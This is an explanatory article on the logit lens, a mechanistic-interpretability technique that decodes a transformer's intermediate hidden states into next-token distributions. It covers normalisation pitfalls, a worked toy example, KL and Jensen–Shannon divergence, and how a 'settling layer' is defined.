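# The logit lens: reading a language model's intermediate predictions and finding where it settles on an answer

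## What is the logit lens, and why can a model's middle layers be read at all?

The logit lens is a technique for reading a language model's intermediate state as a guess about the next word. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and normally converts its internal numbers into a prediction only after the last one. The logit lens applies that conversion at an earlier layer, as if the model had finished. Repeating this at every layer gives a series of guesses. In an example from the course material of the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, the guess for the word after "Miles Davis plays the" starts at "thing", moves to "jazz", stays on "horn" for two readings and ends at "trumpet".

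The logit lens belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output from its internal parts. It takes little compute and no extra training. Its readings are ordinary words, which is much of its appeal but also makes them easy to overinterpret. It is a little odd that the technique works, because nobody trains a model's middle layers to hold anything legible. The explanation for why they often do depends on what each layer passes to the next.

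### What one layer hands to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For example, one of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A token's place in the text is its position, and the model predicts the next token at every position, even where the text already contains that token. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, the students were confused to find predictions all along the sentence, because they had assumed the model made one only at the end.

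*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the standard textbook of the field, describes the rest of the model. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector then passes through the model's layers, of which there may be 12, 96, or more. Each layer has an attention part, which fetches information from earlier positions, and a feedforward part, which works on one position at a time. Each part adds its result to the vector it receives rather than replacing it.

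The running total at a position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin credit this way of looking at a transformer to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In symbols, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the hidden state after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

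where F_ℓ stands for everything layer ℓ computes. It follows that the last hidden state is just a sum: the original embedding plus whatever each layer added.

Three steps follow the last layer. Final normalisation rescales the hidden state so that its numbers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned gain and offset. The unembedding is a fixed matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by this matrix gives each token a raw score, called its logit, which is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as that token's column. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The model's next token comes from this final distribution. In many models the unembedding is the transposed embedding matrix, so the same weights turn tokens into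 vectors at the input and score tokens at the output.

The logit lens applies those same final steps to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so if someone deleted all the later layers, this hidden state would reach the final steps unchanged. The readout is therefore the prediction of a shorter network, though nobody trained that network to predict anything. Whether its predictions resemble the full model's is an empirical question.

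### GPT-2 under the lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), who tried it on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist used part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as a test passage and plotted the top prediction at every second layer for twenty consecutive tokens.

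The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of roughly the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, although some positions skipped a phase. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the top guess was at one point "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", before later layers reached the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, but the text has "billion". The readouts converge on the model's own final answer, which can be wrong, as it was here.

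The top guess is only one of 50,257 tokens in the distribution, so nostalgebraist also tracked how each earlier readout ranked the token that the model eventually put first. In most cases that token was near the top by the middle layers, though the order of the leading candidates was not yet settled. Plots of KL divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, also suggested that the readouts approached the final output gradually. This evidence comes from a handful of passages that one person inspected by eye. It shows that the pattern exists in GPT-2 but gives little indication of how often it holds.

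One of those passages broke the pattern. Its first sentence is about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter, and its second begins "Other times, when people say", so the obvious next token is "plasma" again. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but in the readouts "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers, then jumped to the top. This puzzled nostalgebraist, since a rule as crude as "if the input repeats, keep repeating" would have found the answer immediately. In another example, a text repeated itself over and over, but the repetition showed up in the readouts only in the upper half of the network.

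*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes two patterns as normal. The copied token in a simple repeated sequence may enter the top twenty predictions about halfway through the layers and rise in rank from there, while the readouts for more complex language may stay flat until the last few layers.

### Why decoding works, and why it need not

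nostalgebraist offered an explanation with two parts. One is the addition described above. A layer computes x + f(x), and the easiest thing for it to do with x is to leave it alone, since that only requires f to be zero. Unless training gives a layer some reason to change what the coordinates mean, they go on meaning what they meant before. A direction that the unembedding reads as "trumpet" after layer 48 is then likely to be a direction for "trumpet" after layer 30 too.

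The other part is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squares of a model's weights. Squaring makes one big change dearer than many small ones. Suppose that turning an input into a prediction takes a total change of size 1. A single layer doing all of it pays 1² = 1. Forty-eight layers doing an equal share each pay (1/48)², which comes to 1/48 altogether. Training therefore favours models that move towards the output bit by bit, and in such a model the middle layers should look like partly finished versions of the end. (The sum treats the size of a weight and the size of the change it produces as the same thing, which is rough at best. This is a plausibility argument and no more.)

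Neither consideration guarantees that middle layers will be readable, as nostalgebraist pointed out. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at each layer before doing anything else. In a toy example, the hidden state has two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome", so the state (1, 0) decodes as "Paris". If a middle layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The following layers can have weights suited to the rotated coordinates, and the last layer can rotate everything back. The model loses no information and still answers "Paris", but the lens gives "Rome" when applied in the middle.

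A rotation interferes with the logit lens only if it differs from layer to layer. Barez and colleagues observe that the residual stream's individual axes have no special role, so rotating the whole stream, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, leaves the computation unchanged. The lens still works after such a rotation because the unembedding rotates too. Rotating the stream at only some layers would distort the lens's output, but it also requires large updates. To get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by addition, a layer has to add (−1, 1), which is longer than the original vector, whereas leaving the state alone requires adding nothing. Residual connections and weight decay together therefore make such a model unlikely, though still possible. The documentation of *Tuned Lens*, a software library for lenses with trained corrections, says the corrections are needed because representations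 can be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers. When nostalgebraist extended the experiment in 2021 to models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, a modified decoder helped a great deal with some of them, which suggests that the plain one had worked poorly on those models.

In GPT-2, the input token almost disappeared from the readouts after the very first layer, and the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the token the model had just read. This is also puzzling, because if hidden states change smoothly and the same table translates at both ends, the early layers should decode as the input token and gradually shift to the next token somewhere in the middle. Jurafsky and Martin describe the residual stream in roughly this way, as representing the current token in the earlier layers and usually the following one in the highest. nostalgebraist wrote "Maybe there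 is some math fact I'm missing here" about the mismatch.

Two commenters on the post, Gurkenglas and algon33, proposed measuring each layer against the input as well as the output, which made the result less puzzling. The input token immediately lost first place, but it often fell only to a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is still fairly high among some 50,000 tokens. The first "plasma" in the passage about plasma kept a strikingly high rank. One guess from nostalgebraist was that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can retrieve them, but "G" and "PT" faded much faster on their first appearance in the other passage, which counts against this guess. The word "plasma" must have survived somewhere in the hidden states, because the model eventually copied it, yet it stayed almost invisible to the lens until the end at the position where the model copied it. The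 unembedding picks out what a vector contributes to the next token, and a hidden state can evidently carry a lot of other information.

### Who can apply it, and how researchers describe it now

The logit lens requires a model's hidden states and its unembedding matrix, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). A company that offers its model only through a chat window or a paid programming interface normally releases neither, so outsiders can apply the lens only to open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published. Using it on large open-weight models has become much easier. Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool that lets people with no programming background run the lens on large models hosted on a shared research service. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia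 and colleagues (2026) fitted 482 trained lenses to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3; earlier trained lenses covered models of up to 20 billion parameters. For a closed model, the developer has to do the work or grant someone access. Barez and colleagues report results from a related lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Anthropic does not publish.

By 2026 the logit lens is a standard tool. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of mechanistic interpretability, and van Duijn and colleagues give it a section of their textbook, where they describe the changing readouts as an "evolution of belief". The surveys give more cautious assessments. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the method is convenient because it needs no labelled data, but they class its evidence as correlational and recommend such lightweight methods for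 screening and generating hypotheses. Barez and colleagues add that a decoded token shows at most what someone could recover from a hidden state, not whether the model uses that information.

An example from Lincroft and colleagues shows why the guarded description fits the evidence better. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the hidden state at the word "Tower" after layer 20 decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. This looks more like an association with the landmark than a prediction of the next token, since neither word is likely to follow "The Eiffel Tower". When the researchers copied the same hidden state into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model changed its answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so something in the state does affect the answer. They had to intervene to learn this, because the readout would have looked the same even if the later layers had ignored the state.

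## How is an intermediate layer turned into a distribution over tokens?

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the logit lens as the model's own calculation with everything the later layers add set to zero. For layer ℓ, what remains is

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the hidden state, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding, written here with one row per token. The result, p_ℓ, is the lens readout.

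A researcher runs the model once over the text, stores the hidden state after every layer at every position, and applies the formula to each stored state. One run is enough even for a long text that the model wrote itself, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its hidden states don't depend on what comes after it.

### A model with three tokens

Suppose a very small model has just read "The capital of France is". Each of its hidden states has two numbers, and its vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding are "Paris" (1, 0), "Rome" (0, 1) and "the" (−1, −1). The model's final step before the unembedding is root-mean-square normalisation, which many recent models use. This divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared numbers, without first subtracting the mean, then multiplies the result by a learned gain, here 2 for both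 numbers.

Take a middle layer with hidden state (1, 2). The squares are 1 and 4, their average is 2.5, and the root of that is 1.58. Dividing gives (0.63, 1.26), and the gain doubles this to (1.26, 2.53). The row for "Paris" picks out the first number and the row for "Rome" the second, while "the" gets minus their sum, −3.79. Raising e to these three logits gives 3.54, 12.55 and 0.02, which add up to 16.12. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.22, 0.78 and 0.001. The other two layers work the same way:

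| Layer | Hidden state | After normalisation | Logits (Paris, Rome, the) | Readout (Paris, Rome, the) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (−3, −3) | (−2, −2) | −2, −2, 4 | 0.002, 0.002, 0.995 |
| Middle | (1, 2) | (1.26, 2.53) | 1.26, 2.53, −3.79 | 0.22, 0.78, 0.001 |
| End | (6, 2) | (2.68, 0.89) | 2.68, 0.89, −3.58 | 0.86, 0.14, 0.002 |

The top guess moves from "the" to "Rome" to "Paris". Between the middle and the end, the logit for "Rome" drops from 2.53 to 0.89, although the second number in the hidden state is 2 both times. The later layers added (5, 0), which made the vector longer, so normalisation divided both numbers by a larger amount. A token's logit can therefore fall even when no layer has reduced the part of the hidden state that it depends on.

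### Normalising exactly once

The lens should include the normalisation because, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) points out, the unembedding was trained on normalised vectors. Written descriptions often omit this step. The algorithm in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) multiplies the raw hidden state by the output matrix, and so does the formula in Northeastern University's *Week 1*, the course page with the Miles Davis example. In the toy model, omitting the normalisation keeps the tokens in the same order but raises the probability of "Paris" at the last layer from 0.86 to 0.98. Real models have a different gain for each coordinate, so the omission can also change the order.

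Normalising twice is an easier mistake to make. Common software returns a list of hidden states in which only the last has already gone through the final normalisation, so a loop that normalises every state normalises the last one twice. With equal gains, as in the toy model, the second pass changes nothing. But suppose the gains are 1 and 2, and the two numbers in the last state start in the ratio 6 to 2. One pass makes the ratio 6 to 4, and the model outputs "Paris". A second pass makes it 6 to 8, and the lens gives "Rome".

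*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studies questions that a model gets wrong although the right answer is decodable from its middle layers. An earlier version of the paper made the error of normalising twice. Ruscio and Thompson later compared both calculations with the real output on 50 questions for each of eight models. The lens gave the model's own top token in 96 to 100% of cases when they normalised once, and in 16 to 88% when they normalised twice. The lowest figure was for Qwen2.5-3B, even though its distorted logits still had a correlation of about 0.96 with the correct ones, so checking only the correlation would probably have missed the error. The earlier version also reported a split between model families, which the corrected numbers did not support.

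*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of why a model uses a word that the prompt forbids, corrects the same error in its own first version. Rana reran all the experiments and now checks on every prompt that the last layer's readout matches the model's output. This is the basic test of any implementation. At the last layer there are no later additions to set to zero, so the two must be identical in exact arithmetic. Rounding can leave small differences when the two calculations use different numerical precision. In Ruscio and Thompson's runs on the newer Qwen3 models, logits differed by at most 0.12, and the remaining disagreements about the top token occurred only where the model's own logits were exactly tied. The comparison should also use a single run. When Rana put the same prompt into different batches, its next-token probabilities differed by a median of 0.003, but by 0.18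 in the worst of 250 prompts.

Code that never normalises can still pass this test. If the last state comes from one of those ready-made lists, it is already normalised, so its readout will be correct even though every earlier one is wrong. It is safer to capture the last state before the final normalisation and put it through the same function as all the others.

Some libraries also merge the final normalisation's gain into the unembedding when they load a model. According to the Tuned Lens documentation, users should turn this off in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, because the lens applies the normalisation itself. Models also differ in how their parts are named and arranged, so *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) provides a common interface to more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families. It includes a logit lens and validation tests that users can run on their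 own models.

Code that passes the test can still differ in what it divides by. The function described in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* rescales every layer's state by the factor that the model used for its last state. In the toy model, this divides (1, 2) by 4.47 instead of 1.58, which changes the middle readout from (0.22, 0.78, 0.001) to (0.37, 0.57, 0.06). "Rome" still leads, but by much less. A shared divisor lets contributions from different layers add up to the final logit. For "Paris", the final logit of 2.683 is the sum of 0.447 from the middle state and 2.236 from the layers after it. Dividing each state by its own factor gives the prediction of the shortened network, which is what the formula above defines. Neither method is a bug, but their probabilities are not comparable.

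All this assumes that the model normalises the input to each attention or feedforward part but leaves the residual stream itself unchanged. Belrose and colleagues note that this design is by far the more common among leading models. Other transformers normalise the residual stream after each addition, so removing what the later layers add does not remove their normalisations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess-playing network Leela, zeroes what the later layers add but keeps their normalisations.

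### Which vector to read

The lens can also read the residual stream partway through a layer, between the attention part and the feedforward part. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, read it just before each part to find where models lose the right answer to questions like how many times "p" occurs in "apple". Suppose one layer takes the toy model from (1, 2) to (6, 2), with attention adding (3, 0) and the feedforward part adding (2, 0). Reading only at the end of the layer shows that the layer replaced "Rome" with "Paris". The extra reading, at (4, 2), shows that "Paris" was already ahead after attention.

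*decoding intermediate activations in llama 2 7b*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also decodes each part's output before it is added to the stream. These readouts were often interpretable and gave some intuition about what different layers do. They have to be interpreted with care, however, because normalisation removes the size of each output. An attention output of (3, 0) and one of (0.03, 0) both decode to "Paris" at 0.94, although the second would barely affect the total. Dividing every part's output by the same number avoids this problem, so Rana uses this method to measure how far each part pushes towards the forbidden word.

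Differences in layer labels are a smaller problem. The example in the TransformerLens documentation gets nine readings from an eight-layer model, because it reads the stream before each layer and once more at the end. Its reading labelled "7" is taken before layer 7, but another program may use the same label for the reading after layer 7. Two studies can therefore differ by one layer only because they label their readings differently.

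The position matters more, because a readout concerns the *next* token. In "The capital of France is Paris", the readings that bear on "Paris" are at "is", and the readings at "Paris" concern whatever follows, perhaps a full stop. Tuned Lens therefore shifts the text by one position when it lines up readouts with the tokens they should predict. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), which studies why models miscount things in a list, reads both the last token of the prompt and an average over the tokens that mention the items, for each of 500 prompts. The model produces its answer from the state at the last token. The average can show a researcher what information the model has gathered about the items, but the model itself never computes a readout from it.

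Even the last token of the prompt may be the wrong place to read the answer if the model doesn't answer at once. Ruscio and Thompson found that models without chat training often began with an introductory word, so they put three worked examples before each question and required that at least 70% of the fully correct answers begin with an accepted answer token.

Many answers are longer than one token, and most studies then track only the first. A word with a space before it is usually a different token from the same word without one, so Ruscio and Thompson tokenise the prompt and answer together to get the right first token. Rana's measure of how strongly the model favours a word adds up several spellings, with and without a space and in different capitalisations. But several answers can share a first token, as "New York" and "New Zealand" do, so a lens that tracks only that token shows how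 an answer begins, not the full answer. When Ruscio and Thompson edited the last hidden state to favour the correct first token, the models produced that token in 83 to 93% of the cases they had been getting wrong, but the full answer was correct in only 31 to 38%.

Repeating an analysis on single-token answers alone is an easy way to check whether the shortcut for multi-token answers affects the result. Across all of Rana's 2,500 prompts, the instruction not to use a word reduced its probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes, comparing prompts where the word was initially about equally likely. The figure was 0.67 on the 1,071 prompts with single-token answers, so the shortcut did little harm, at least in that study.

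### What to keep from each readout

Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual presentation as a grid of layers and positions, with the top token in each cell and a colour showing either its probability, its rank, or the entropy of the readout, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Each of these numbers gives only part of the information in the distribution.

Reporting only the top token gives "Rome" for the toy model's middle layer and leaves out the 0.22 on "Paris". The top token also may not be a candidate answer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines models that judge news stories by answering A or B, and in the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word instead. One remedy is to keep only the two answer letters and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. In that study, confidence measured with and without this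 restriction agreed closely on all large effects, though one small effect had no reliable sign. The restriction can mislead in early layers. The toy model's early readout is an even split when restricted to "Paris" and "Rome", even though almost all of the probability is on "the".

A token's probability barely reflects changes in its rank while many other tokens score higher. The TransformerLens documentation tracks " road" as the next token after "Why did the chicken cross the" in a very small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At the first reading, 4,442 tokens score higher than " road". That number drops to 78 by the seventh reading, then rises to 387 before ending at 6. A token with 78 others above it can have a probability of at most 1 in 79, or about 1.3%, so nearly all of this movement would look like a flat line near zero on an ordinary probability plot. Rana's curves for the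 forbidden word are near zero for the first 22 of 28 layers, so they can't show whether the word was rising in rank during those layers.

Rank has the opposite weakness. In the toy model, "Paris" goes from joint second in the early layer to second in the middle one, while its probability grows about ninetyfold. When the candidates are known in advance, the difference between their logits is often a better choice because it doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary. For "Paris" minus "Rome", it goes from 0 to −1.26 to 1.79. Datta and colleagues use a logit difference to track support for the correct count, and a probability gap to measure how much more probable the model's actual answer is than the correct one. Entropy measures how concentrated a readout is but not which tokens it favors, so it can't distinguish a model that is sure of "Rome" from one that is equally sure of "Paris".

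Only the whole distribution keeps all the information in the readout. But 50,000 numbers per cell are too many to read, so it also needs a summary, usually its divergence from the final distribution.

### The cost on a long transcript

Readouts for a single sentence take up little space, but those for a long transcript can take up a lot. The number of scores is the number of layers times the number of positions times the vocabulary size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a full set of readouts for a 100,000-token transcript contains 80 × 100,000 × 128,000 scores, or about a trillion. At two bytes each, they would fill 2 terabytes.

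Each score takes 8,192 multiplications, so reading all 80 layers takes about 84 billion multiplications per position. Running the model takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, or 70 billion per position, leaving aside the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. Reading every layer therefore takes slightly more computation than running the model. For the largest GPT-2 the ratio is higher, at 3.9 billion multiplications against about 1.6 billion, because its vocabulary is large relative to the rest of the model. Belrose and colleagues report that vocabulary sizes range from about 50,000 tokens to over 250,000.

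Storage is the easier of the two requirements to reduce. The hidden states in the example take up about 130 gigabytes, a fifteenth of the space needed for the scores, and a program can decode them in small batches, keeping only a summary of the scores. The top token, its probability and one divergence for each of the 8 million combinations of layer and position fit into about 100 megabytes.

Computing fewer scores reduces the arithmetic. Reading every eighth layer cuts it by a factor of eight, but locates any change only to within eight layers. Reading only some positions also cuts it proportionally, if they can be chosen without reading them all first. Restricting the vocabulary cuts it the most, because the logit difference between two candidate tokens requires only their two rows of the unembedding instead of all 128,000. But softmax divides by a total over all tokens, so a token's true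 probability can't be computed without the other scores. Its rank and any divergence over the full distribution also require them.

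## How is distance from the final answer measured, and which layer counts as the settling point?

The toy model's middle layer gives "Rome" a probability of 0.78, while its final distribution gives "Paris" 0.86. Anyone can see that the two differ, but to compare millions of readouts, researchers need a number for how much. Most use Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a final distribution p and a readout q, it is

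KL(p || q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It helps to think of q as a forecast. When a token with forecast probability q(v) turns up, the surprise is −ln q(v), which is zero for a certainty and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. KL(p || q) is the average extra surprise that comes from forecasting with q when the tokens really follow p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

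Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with 1 nat equal to 1.44 bits. Papers use both, so a threshold of "1" means little without its unit. For the toy model's middle layer, the sum is

0.855 ln(0.855/0.220) + 0.143 ln(0.143/0.779) + 0.0016 ln(0.0016/0.0014) = 1.16 − 0.24 + 0.00 = 0.92 nats

The early layer's distance from the final distribution is 5.57 nats. "Paris" alone contributes 5.00 of that, because its probability is 0.86 in the final distribution and only 0.002 in the early readout.

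### Which distribution comes first

Swapping the two distributions changes the result. KL(layer || final) is 1.02 nats for the middle layer and 6.36 for the early one. The two orders can differ much more. If a layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the final distribution gives them 0.999 and 0.001, the divergence is 0.69 nats with the final distribution first and 2.76 with the layer first.

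KL divergence weights each token by its probability under the first distribution, so the two directions are sensitive to different disagreements. KL(final || layer) is large when a layer assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely in the final distribution. The probability the layer assigns to other tokens matters only because it leaves less for that token. KL(layer || final) is large when the layer assigns substantial probability to a token that has almost none in the final distribution.

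Belrose and colleagues train their lenses with the final distribution as the first argument of the KL divergence. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026), a study of six open-weight models, plots its curves with the layer's distribution first. A threshold chosen for one order does not carry over to the other.

KL divergence is also infinite if the second distribution gives exactly zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the first. In theory, softmax never produces an exact zero, but rounding can. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), which compares a model's readouts for two ambiguous words at each layer, reports non-finite values in the final layers of a Llama model and uses ranks instead. Working with log-probabilities throughout usually avoids the problem.

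Saving only part of each readout creates a similar problem. Hu stored the 256 most probable tokens per layer and gave any missing token a probability of one in a billion. With that floor, no divergence can exceed about 20.7 nats, and the values for badly mismatched readouts partly reflect the choice of floor. *LESS Is More* (2026), a method for language models that generate text by revising it over many steps, has a neater solution. It merges all unlisted tokens into one entry, which preserves their total probability. Merging tokens never increases a divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full divergence.

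### A change of answer or a change of confidence

With a threshold of 1 nat, the toy model's middle layer counts as settled, although its top token is "Rome" and the model answers "Paris". At another position, a layer's readout might be (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the final distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The layer's top token already matches the model's answer and only its probability has yet to rise, but the divergence is 0.81 nats, nearly as high as for "Rome". With a slightly flatter readout of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), the top token would still match, but the divergence would be 0.97 nats, higher than for "Rome".

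KL divergence reflects changes in confidence as well as changes of answer. When the final distribution is almost certain of one token, the divergence is roughly −ln of the probability the layer gives that token. A threshold of 1 nat then requires a probability of at least 0.37, a threshold of 0.5 requires 0.61, and a threshold of 0.1 requires 0.90. The 0.1 threshold guarantees that the layer's top token matches the final one, but it excludes every layer that has the same top token with only moderate confidence.

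A simple remedy is to plot the two changes separately. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Words to Amino Acids* for 26 protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. At each layer they recorded the KL divergence and how often the top prediction matched the final one. In many of the models, the match was already fairly high in early layers and changed little through much of the network, while the divergence fell mainly towards the end. Siji and colleagues conclude that later layers mostly adjust confidence. The larger models in the ESM2 family fit this less well, since their top predictions came to match the final ones mostly in the last layers. A match is also easier to reach with about 20 amino acids than with 100,000 tokens, so text models may not show the same split.

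### The plots of 2020 and their correction

*interpreting GPT* showed KL(final || layer) for GPT-2 as a grid of colours, with the input embeddings as an extra row before the first layer. The values in that row were so high that nostalgebraist capped the colour scale at 30 to keep the other differences visible. The divergence was far lower after the first layer and then declined gradually, which nostalgebraist described as "one discontinuous jump" followed by smooth progress to the final output.

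The commenter Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. nostalgebraist then added a correction to the post. Because KL divergence is not a distance, a falling curve does not trace a path through any space, and the picture of a jump followed by a smooth approach was misleading.

The change in KL(final || layer) between two layers can be a poor measure of how much the readout changed. Suppose the final distribution over two tokens is (0.5, 0.5), and the readouts at two successive layers are (0.01, 0.99) and (0.1, 0.9). KL(final || layer) drops from 1.61 to 0.51 nats, but the divergence between the two layers is only 0.14 nats, or 0.07 in the other direction. The curve can also stay flat while the readout changes a lot. If the final distribution over three tokens is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the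 readout changes from (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) to (0.02, 0.02, 0.96), KL(final || layer) stays at 3.76 nats even though the top token is different.

In GPT-2, the input row puts nearly all its probability on the token the model has just read and almost none on the token it will predict. KL(final || layer) has no upper limit for such a mismatch. Gurkenglas and algon33 had proposed comparing each layer with the input. That comparison uses KL(input || layer), which is close to −ln of the probability that the layer gives to the input token. It still showed the jump, but the jump was much smaller and no value reached 30. So the readouts do change abruptly at the first layer, though by less than the original plots suggested.

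*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) measures the size of each step directly, by computing the KL divergence between each layer's readout and the next one's in both directions and averaging the two. In its new architecture, whose layers differ in width, the readouts change more gradually than in an ordinary transformer through much of the network, then change rapidly in the last layers. This measure would detect the hidden change of top token in the example above. But it doesn't measure distance from the final answer, so many small steps could add up to a large change without any of them standing out.

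### Defining the settling layer

The settling layer turns a whole curve into one number. Write D(m) for the divergence between the final distribution and the readout of layer m, and choose a threshold ε. The settling layer is

the smallest ℓ for which D(m) ≤ ε at every layer m ≥ ℓ

The divergence must also stay below the threshold at every later layer. Suppose that six layers have divergences of 3.0, 0.8, 2.5, 1.2, 0.6 and 0 nats, and the threshold is 1 nat. The divergence first falls below the threshold at layer 2 but rises above it again at layer 3. The settling layer is layer 5, because the divergence stays below the threshold from there on.

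Some published definitions use the first crossing instead. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) replace each layer's divergence with the lowest value up to that layer, then choose the first layer where this running minimum is under the threshold. They call this a strict notion of settling, but a running minimum can never rise, so their rule gives layer 2 in the example and ignores the later reversal.

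The layer where the correct token first becomes the top prediction and the layer from which it stays there can both be informative. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) measured both in GPT-2, using questions accompanied by several documents, one of which contained the answer. The gap between the two layers was widest, on average, when that document was in the middle of the prompt, where the model's accuracy was also lowest.

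The divergence is zero at the last layer by construction, so every position has a settling layer, even if its readout changes until the very end. The definition also requires the final distribution, so the settling layer can be identified only after the run has finished. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) observes that a similar measure for models that work on tables of data is retrospective in the same way. The settling layer does not show whether the model had in any sense decided by then.

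### Other rules, other layers

Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, removes two of KL's inconveniences. It compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p || m) + ½ KL(q || m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the same whichever distribution comes first and, as *Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes, cannot exceed ln 2, which is 0.69 nats or 1 bit. *LESS Is More* argues that a bounded scale makes it easier to use one threshold for different positions, models and tasks. But *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate JSD threshold for each architecture, and still labels too many tokens as late-settling for the label to be useful alone.

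JSD also doesn't separate a difference in the top answer from a difference in confidence. It is 0.32 bits for the toy model's "Rome" readout and 0.34 bits for the hesitant readout (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the layer with the right top token measures as slightly farther from the final output.

The choice of rule matters a great deal even in a model with three layers:

| Rule | Early | Middle | End | Settles at |
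|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, final first, at most 1 nat | 5.57 | 0.92 | 0 | Middle |
| KL, final first, at most 0.5 nats | 5.57 | 0.92 | 0 | End |
| KL, layer first, at most 1 nat | 6.36 | 1.02 | 0 | End |
| JSD, at most 0.5 bits | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0 | Middle |
| Same top token as the final distribution | the | Rome | Paris | End |
| "Paris" ranked in the top two | tied 2nd | 2nd | 1st | Early |
| Entropy, at most 0.6 nats | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.42 | Early |

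Entropy gives the oddest result, because the early layer's prediction is the most confident of the three, and that prediction is "the". Something similar happens in real models, where Hu found that entropy first rises with depth and then falls around the middle of the network, well before the top token settles. A rule based on entropy alone would often pick a layer whose top token later changes.

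Rules based on rank are lenient in a different way. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that the word for a given emotion first enters the top 50 tokens at a median of layer 23, over 90 runs of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. By layer 20, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states could already recognise the emotion with almost its best accuracy. The hidden states can therefore contain information about the emotion before its word reaches even the top 50. The rule also needs a target word chosen in advance, and it does not require the word to stay in the top 50.

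The top-token rule is easy to reproduce because it needs no threshold, but it is sensitive to near-ties. If the final layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, and the layer before reverses those probabilities, the rule places the settling point at the last layer, although the two distributions differ by only 0.0003 nats.

Flat final distributions have the opposite effect on KL divergence. For a readout that spreads probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, KL(final || layer) equals ln V minus the entropy of the final distribution. With 128,000 tokens, this is 11.8 nats if the model ends up certain of one token, but only 4.9 if it ends up spread evenly over 1,000. At positions with many possible continuations, the readout therefore starts closer to the final distribution and may go below a threshold at an earlier layer, even if the model has done nothing earlier. Recording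 the final entropy next to the settling layer makes these cases visible.

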